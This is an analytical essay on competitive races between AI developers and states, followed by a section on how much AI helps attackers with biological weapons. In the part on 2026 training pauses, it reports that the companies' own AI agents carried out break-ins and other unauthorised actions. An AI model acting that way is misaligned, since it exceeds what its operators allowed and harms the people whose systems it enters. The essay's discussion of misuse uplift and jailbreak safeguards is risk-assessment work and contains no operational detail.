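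*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries. When the perceived risks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although both countries may still speed up. In the model, cooperation depends on how great governments believe the risk to be.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger doesn't encourage restraint if everyone suffers the catastrophe regardless of who causes it. A country can't escape the catastrophe by staying out of the race, so its size doesn't affect the country's decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance of ruin whether or not a second country joins the race, and that victory is worth 100 while defeat or staying out is worth 0. Joining with an even chance of winning is then worth 35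 more than staying out (70% of 50), whether ruin would mean a loss of 1,000 or a million.

The argument works only if joining adds nothing to the danger. If the second country's entry raises the chance of ruin from 30% to 35%, and ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, joining brings an expected gain of 32.5 and an expected loss of 50. A worse catastrophe would make the loss larger. Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they study countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan studies a race already under way in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan's assumption may fit the last weeks of a close race better than the years before, when each side can still see the other slow down and respond.

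*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models those longer contests. Two companies can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a hazard arises whenever the leading company gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on three rates: α, at which a company's profits grow with its own capability; β, at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows; and *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing cannot. Between these limits, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

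Real developers don't know how large the risk is, and a race leaves the decision to whichever of them is least worried. Suppose the true risk is 15% and three companies estimate it at 8%, 15% and 22%, so their average is correct. If each will stop only when its own estimate is above 10%, the company at 8% will carry on, and the other two may then feel they have to follow. This can happen even if no company is reckless or values winning above survival.

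Misjudgement is probably only part of the explanation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits the idea that competition itself changes how people weigh a risk. The players were not risking their own destruction, though, so the game can't show whether people would behave the same way if they were.

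### Race rhetoric

Talk of a race can help to create one, because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If American officials hear every week that China will never slow down, they have less reason to offer a deal, and Chinese officials who hear the American response have less reason to accept one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. The risks they considered include weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

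Grace objects to two conclusions that people draw from the word "race". One is that winning matters so much that it justifies large risks to other people. The other is that rivals are so committed to winning that nobody should bother trying to coordinate with them. Both would follow if moving fast really were in a developer's interest, but they don't follow merely because several developers are moving fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race, and so partly creates the threat it cites.

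The companies that describe AI as a race stand to gain from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology firms have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. A commercial motive doesn't make such claims false, but it is a good reason to check them against how companies and states actually behave.

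### When rivals can cooperate

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing work by Askell and colleagues, describes a race as a collective action problem in which all the companies end up investing less in safety than they would like, yet their relative positions stay much the same. If they all raised their standards together, none would need to lose its place.

In the 2013 model, both teams can gain from such a deal, but one may have a reason to break it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the second team's is 0.3. If the second team promised not to overtake, the leader could choose complete safety, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6. But the second team could then break its promise, overtake with a safety level just below 0.8 and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the second team would gain nothing from the agreement.

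Cheating is harder if rivals can see each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens when companies keep new models secret for a time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company that breaks an understanding build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of danger restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Openness does more good when rivals can respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react, so openness does more harm because it only shows the leader that a rival is close behind.

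Sharing the gains from winning also weakens the reason to hurry. Tan proposes making the winner share its gains and making developers liable for unsafe releases. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that this can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every company immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No company could then get ahead, and the companies in Gan's model slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan accepts that in practice companies would publish late and hold things back, and that foreign rivals would read the results. The model also covers only the danger from misaligned AI, not what criminals might do with the published work.

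A company that slows down alone achieves much less than if all of them slow down together. When one of Gan's companies slows to the jointly chosen pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. This gives some support to the common worry that a careful developer who slows down will lose the lead to a careless one. But the careful developer's speed also pushes the others to go faster, so the worry doesn't show that it should go as fast as possible.

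### How to count a race

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and that the catastrophe would happen in only one of the ways below. Each column gives the risk in percentage points.

| Pathway | With a race | Without a race | Due to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Misuse | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Other causes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
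| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The race accounts for 4 of the 10 points, three in the row for loss of control and one in the row for misuse. Adding a row for racing as a fourth pathway would count those four points twice and bring the total to 14. *The AI Risk Spectrum* avoids this mistake by calling race dynamics a "risk amplifier" and keeping them separate from the dangers they amplify.

Racing's 4 points should not be ranked between the 6 and the 3 in the table, because three of them are also counted in the 6 for loss of control. Solving loss of control completely would remove those three as well. Removing all 4 points by ending the race would also require every developer to stop racing. If only one company withdrew, the reduction would be smaller.

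Racing's contribution is harder to calculate when a second factor, such as weak government oversight, also raises the risk. Suppose ending the race alone lowers the total from 10 points to 6, fixing oversight alone lowers it to 5, and doing both lowers it to 4. Ending the race then removes 4 points if it happens first, but only 1 if oversight has already been fixed. The separate effects add up to 9 points, though doing both removes only 6. Gan has the same difficulty separating the contest for first place from each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and coordination, but the average over both orders of removal is 65%. Anyone who claims that racing causes a given percentage of AI risk should therefore state what else they assume has changed.

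There is a good argument for putting a cause like racing first, because ending the race would lower several risks at once, perhaps including some nobody has thought of yet. It would also give developers time to use safety measures they already have but consider too slow.

A treaty that limits speed acts on a race as directly as a filter that refuses to help with a biological weapon acts on misuse. The usual reply is that only pathways can be blocked directly, which goes too far if it means that nobody can act on a risk factor. Still, a race is harder to stop. An engineer can build the filter, or a reliable way to shut a system down, and these can work even while the race continues. Ending the race requires rivals to agree and keep their word, and even then 6 of the 10 points would remain. But the race can also undo the engineer's work, because a company may remove the filter if it decides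 that the filter delays its product.

The choice between the two approaches depends on how much risk a given effort is likely to remove. With the figures in the table above, a negotiation with a 10% chance of ending the race would remove 0.4 points on average. A technical advance that cut the risk of loss of control by a tenth would remove 0.6 points if the race continued, but only 0.3 if it ended. If the two cost the same and the race would otherwise continue, the technical work is the better choice unless the negotiation has more than a 15% chance of success.

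## Do companies and states cut safety to stay ahead?

If the models of racing are right, a developer with close rivals takes fewer precautions than it would alone. Nobody can observe the same company with and without competitors, so the evidence has to come from what developers promise, what they do when safety is expensive, and what their staff describe. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Developers made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do, but two leading companies later held back valuable models while others kept releasing theirs.

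Hurry alone is weak evidence of racing. A company with no competitors might still rush because every month of delay costs it revenue, or because its leaders think the technology will save lives.

### Promises with an exit

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By November 2026 the company was arguing that AI developers must continue to compete, commercially and nationally. This doesn't strictly break the Charter, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to count, but that discretion makes the promise a weak restraint.

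Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a more precise commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, described the rule for a model that could greatly help people with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. Anthropic would have to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so at once, it would have to take temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

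In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong written evidence for the theory because it makes pausing depend on the size of a lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way, choosing complete safety only when its rivals are far enough behind. However, the new policy allows Anthropic to continue but doesn't require it to, and the company has since voluntarily delayed a training run.

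The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Such a clause is sensible in that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once someone else has released it. But if every developer had one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry, even if each of the other companies stayed a little stricter than the careless one.

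### Pressure inside the companies

Some of the most direct evidence concerns testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made testing faster. Both could be true. To tell whether safety suffered, we would need to know what the shorter tests missed.

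Rivals can affect a company's pace. OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025). But such an emergency might mean longer hours and cancelled side projects without any change to safety tests.

Anthropic faced similar pressure in February 2025. According to Infobae, its safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed the model was less capable than the staff had feared. The company put safety first, but Amodei said market pressure made even this short delay painful.

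In July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that has since gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, people with a large say in how fast their companies move. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

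The statement is good evidence that decision-makers feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that they have given in to it, because it identifies no skipped test or rushed release. Executives also benefit from blaming competition, because doing so makes their own speed look unavoidable. In a personal comment, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training without a general agreement, though neither had stopped altogether.

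OpenAI returned to the problem on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, complaining of having to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is the trust problem in a stag hunt. The uncertainty made restraint harder but did not rule it out, since OpenAI had already paused some work despite it. OpenAI's competitors face the same uncertainty about OpenAI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify the progress figures OpenAI published to help establish a shared measure.

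### Five decisions to hold back

The main evidence against the theory comes from the second half of 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Yes |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Training in some environments, and work on new product features | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes |
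| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Earlier models had caused incidents; researchers raised concerns about this one before release |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until January 2027 | No, according to Anthropic |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning then improves the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

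The first three decisions followed break-ins and other unauthorised actions by the companies' own AI agents. After an incident, a company has reasons to pause that have little to do with its general attitude to risk. It may face lawsuits and worried customers, and it has to repair the fault before its agents do more damage. A pause shows that competition didn't outweigh these pressures combined. We don't know what the company would do about a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident. Fortune quoted Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who credited the employees' statement for the pauses but wanted the next one to happen "proactively".

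OpenAI did accept delays and higher computing costs. In August it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the systems it covered. On monitored work costing $100 million, that would be another $20 million. A company that cared only about speed would avoid this expense unless it thought an unmonitored system would cost it more.

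But the August pause did not slow everything. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's own figures that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025 in mid-August, about when the company announced the pause. A company can therefore stop particular training runs while its research as a whole speeds up. The pause may still have been meaningful, because some of those experiments may have been safety work.

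Critics also question how OpenAI behaved before the pause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's duties to the public, examined the decisions surrounding the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, including how soon to resume training and evaluating the same models after only a partial fix. A hasty restart would be consistent with racing, but it could also come from overconfidence in the fix.

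Anthropic's changes went beyond training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to safety work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Temporarily giving up product work is harder to dismiss as public relations than an announcement alone.

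The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a precaution. On 28 September OpenAI halted the model's rollout because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was by then under close scrutiny, so another incident would have been unusually damaging, but it still gave up a product it had planned to sell.

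The clearest case is Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November. Amodei said that the company would move the start of pretraining from November to January, or later if safety progress was inadequate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his statement that no particular incident prompted the decision. His statement is the only evidence for this, and the delay followed months of incidents across the industry. But the company delayed a model it had not yet begun to pretrain, when it had a strong commercial reason to begin.

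Six weeks is a smaller loss when compared with a company's own rate of progress than with its lead over rivals. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would make as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks. But Amodei said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

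Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. In August, Heath had suggested that the stock market would have reacted strongly to OpenAI's pause if the company had been listed. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days when it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading can't show why. If investors do reward caution, companies lose less by delaying than they do in models of racing.

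Companies may also have commercial reasons to hold back. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), Siegler suggested that the leading companies might have gone quiet in August because they wanted rules that would shut out newcomers, wanted to cut spending before selling shares, or were short of computing power. Siegler also suggested that they might have been frightened by what their models could do. The increased monitoring and the transfer of engineers fit concern about the models better than a shortage of computing power, but a company could have had both.

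The pauses show that competition doesn't always override safety, but competition could still make developers less careful than they would otherwise be. For example, a company that pauses for six weeks may be racing if it would have paused for six months without rivals.

### What competitors did meanwhile

Commercial competition continued through the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. On the same day OpenAI halved the prices of two GPT-6 models, according to Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026). Neither move shows a cut in safety, but both show that the restraint was limited, since the companies kept competing for customers with the models they already had.

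Google had more reason to hurry because it had fallen behind. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that it abandoned the model. Clubic blames coding performance that fell short of Google's internal targets. A developer may therefore drop a release for reasons unrelated to safety, so a cancelled model does not by itself prove a company's claim that it made a sacrifice for safety.

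In September Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, said that Google wanted to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible". He added that fast updates would continue, according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that a stronger model, Carbon, followed two weeks after Argon became widely available. Kavukcuoglu said Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". By the time it released Neon, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

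This record only partly fits the laboratory game described earlier, in which players who were behind took the unsafe option more often. Google hurried, but it has not admitted to weakening its safeguards, and nobody has shown that it did. It gave Carbon first to selected cybersecurity experts and said it was strengthening protections alongside capabilities. OpenAI's shelved release cannot have caused Google's hurry, because Kavukcuoglu had already announced his plans. The releases mainly show that when a careful company waits, a rival may use the time to catch up or overtake it.

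### Can competition improve safety?

Amodei argues that rivalry can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defines a "race to the top" as setting an example of responsible practice and using market forces to make other companies copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

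The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own account, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Some practices may also spread for other reasons. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to the access employees have. Soon afterwards, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI also had to answer for a recent disaster of its own.

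Amodei concedes that Anthropic can influence others more if it leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds the whole field up. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this the centre of his criticism. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and encourages its rivals to join both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees the added influence as a poor trade for speeding up the field. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead by example, though less powerfully.

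The disagreement depends on how safe the best available practice can make advanced AI. If careful engineering can make it very safe, as Amodei believes, spreading good practice may justify some extra speed. If no known practice is good enough, a company that improves standards while shortening the time left for research could increase the danger. The pauses aren't enough evidence to settle which view is right, though they would support Amodei's more strongly if a competitor with no recent incident copied Anthropic's delay.

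### Washington and Beijing

Companies' motives usually have to be inferred, but President Donald Trump has stated his. After several AI executives called for slower development in September, he refused because China might catch up, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a survey of expert opinion that includes the remark, the security specialist John Strand compared the situation to the nuclear arms race and doubted that one side would slow down unless it believed the other would too. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Trump also called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy".

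However, a government can refuse to slow down without abandoning safety. In August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler. Amodei reports that it later backed an accord with AI companies that favours outside evaluation, and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. The administration's conduct supports the theory on speed, where Trump cites the rival directly, but its record on precautions is mixed.

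Beijing rejected the September proposals. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War plan to contain China. The Korea Times also describes an essay by a senior Chinese security official, who accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Each side was treating the other's lead as a threat, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh have warned that talk of a race could itself cause harm.

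Beijing's answer is a poor test of whether China would slow down. In his essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI, but he also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A government that objected only to the restrictions might have given the same reply. A proposal that limited both countries equally would reveal more about Chinese intentions.

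Chinese developers are close enough to their American rivals to influence American decisions. The Korea Times notes that Chinese models often cost less than American ones and match them on some measures, though not all. On an index that combines nine tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. A developer that is behind may be tempted to save time on testing, but these scores don't show how developers tested their models. The September dispute didn't show this either, because officials argued about chips and national intentions rather than the companies' own safety work. American companies cite Chinese developers as a reason to hurry, but that isn't evidence that those developers are reckless.

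### Rivalry, profit or belief?

Amodei's writing shows that one person can have several motives for hurrying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, which would be a reason to hurry even if there were only one AI company. He also argues that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, which is a reason to hurry only if there are rivals. And Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, has investors who expect a return.

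The motives lead to different behaviour in some circumstances:

| Main reason for hurrying | When safety tests would get shorter | Likely response to an enforceable limit on all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | When a competitor is about to release a model | Accept it |
| Profit | When sales or new investment depend on a release | Resist it if delay costs more than it saves |
| Belief in AI's benefits | When the model promises large benefits, whoever else is close | Accept it only if the danger outweighs the benefits lost |

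A researcher could check the middle column with fairly ordinary records. They would need the dates when each company began and finished its safety tests, the problems it had found by release, and the dates of competitors' launches. If testing regularly got shorter just before a rival's launch and longer when the company had a comfortable lead, rivalry would be the best explanation, provided the pattern held after accounting for better testing tools, which can save time without making tests less careful. Outside evaluators with lasting access could collect these dates, which would make it harder for companies to choose which cases to publicise.

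The last column is harder to interpret, because a leading company may welcome limits that keep newcomers out. Accepting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be more revealing. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour common standards, but a company can support standards in general without giving up much. Someone who believes in AI's benefits might also be content for a careful rival to finish first, like a team with no enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In its Charter, OpenAI promised something close to this.

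For governments, the equivalent test is whether a state relaxes its safety checks when a foreign model catches up. A state's refusal to slow down does not show that it has relaxed them, because a government can keep strict checks while encouraging companies to work fast.

Anthropic's delay offers an early test of whether companies cut safety to stay ahead. Amodei has said that pretraining will start in January 2027 only if the company is satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic published its criteria beforehand and let outside evaluators judge whether it had met them, people could see whether a competitor's release affected the decision. If Anthropic waited longer even after a rival had taken the lead, that would be strong evidence that safety can outweigh competition. Starting on time without meeting the criteria would support the racing theory, especially if internal records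 showed that Anthropic was worried about falling behind.

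## How much does AI help criminals and terrorists cause mass harm?

A deliberate attack needs fewer assumptions about AI than the other disasters that a race could make more likely, because a terrorist's AI only has to do what it is asked. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, whose militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosives. Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed, so this is better evidence that terrorists use AI than that it gives them uplift, which is an extra chance of success compared with other tools.

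CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the usual case for putting misuse first. Weapons have let one person harm more and more people, from about five with a rock to about 250,000 with a nuclear bomb. As more people get hold of a powerful tool, it becomes more likely that one of them will use it to kill. Pathogens are especially dangerous because they spread by themselves. One successful release might be enough to cause mass harm, so defenders would have to stop every serious attempt.

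### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this worry. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that bombs need them.

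His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

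A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. It would take more than a thousand attacks that each killed a million people to reach that number.

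Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that nobody should be confident it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on stronger government as the remedy.

### Do attackers lack only the means?

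The hypothesis assumes that some people would cause mass destruction if they could. A few groups clearly have wanted to. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995. The cult had ample resources but never managed to kill many people with a biological weapon, which suggests that money and determination were not enough.

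Attacks of this kind are very rare. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Amodei, quoted in the same article, fears that AI will give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the intelligence they need to build one.

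Attacks could be rare because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, or because the people who want to can't. AI makes a large difference only in the second case, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right. CeSIA cites an estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow basic instructions for assembling a virus. Suppose the number had been the same for ten years and none of them had used those skills in an attack. Those 300,000 person-years without an attack would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one attack per 100,000 skilled people a year.

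If AI gave three million people the same skills, and they were no more violent than the experts, that upper limit would allow 30 attacks a year. If the true rate were a thousand times lower, there would be about one attack every 33 years. The absence of attacks by experts is therefore little reassurance about a group a hundred times larger.

The larger group might also be more dangerous on average. Years of training may put off impulsive people, and those who finish have a career to lose. But almost anyone can already kill strangers with a car or a knife, and very few do. So the assumption holds for a handful of known groups, but nobody knows how many individuals it holds for.

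### A trial with real novices

Written tests first suggested that AI could supply the missing expertise. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives more recent scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 such questions. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest AI models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices therefore missed much of the help the models could have given them.

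Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

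The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the data make a large effect unlikely but don't show the effect's precise size.

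Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though their model put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure and succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days earlier.

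The trial used models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, newer models should help them more, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them.

The participants were also novices with only four hours of training in using AI, and many could not tell a good answer from a plausible mistake. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than a real attack in other ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide.

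Biologists disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects us. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory work depends on feel and judgement, which people acquire through repeated failure beside an experienced mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support to both views. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which was supposed to depend on this kind of skill, but about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks.

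Planning is another obstacle. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. A novice, unlike an expert, usually could not supply such a hint.

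### From skills to epidemics

To compare this danger with others, we need to estimate the probability of mass death from evidence about laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the attempt with the most participants. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The last column below shows the ten-year risk implied by each of the experts' median answers if the annual risk stayed the same.

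| Assumption | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk.

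The figures are rough. An AI passing a written test should worry us less than millions of people being able to make a virus, yet the median risk estimate was slightly higher for the test. Most participants expected AI to reach the required level on the test after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

Taken literally, this would put the current risk at 1.5% a year. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that figure, because it showed that an AI with high test scores might be little help to a novice. Before the results came out, a separate group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would reach high test scores, but they also overestimated how much it would help people in practice.

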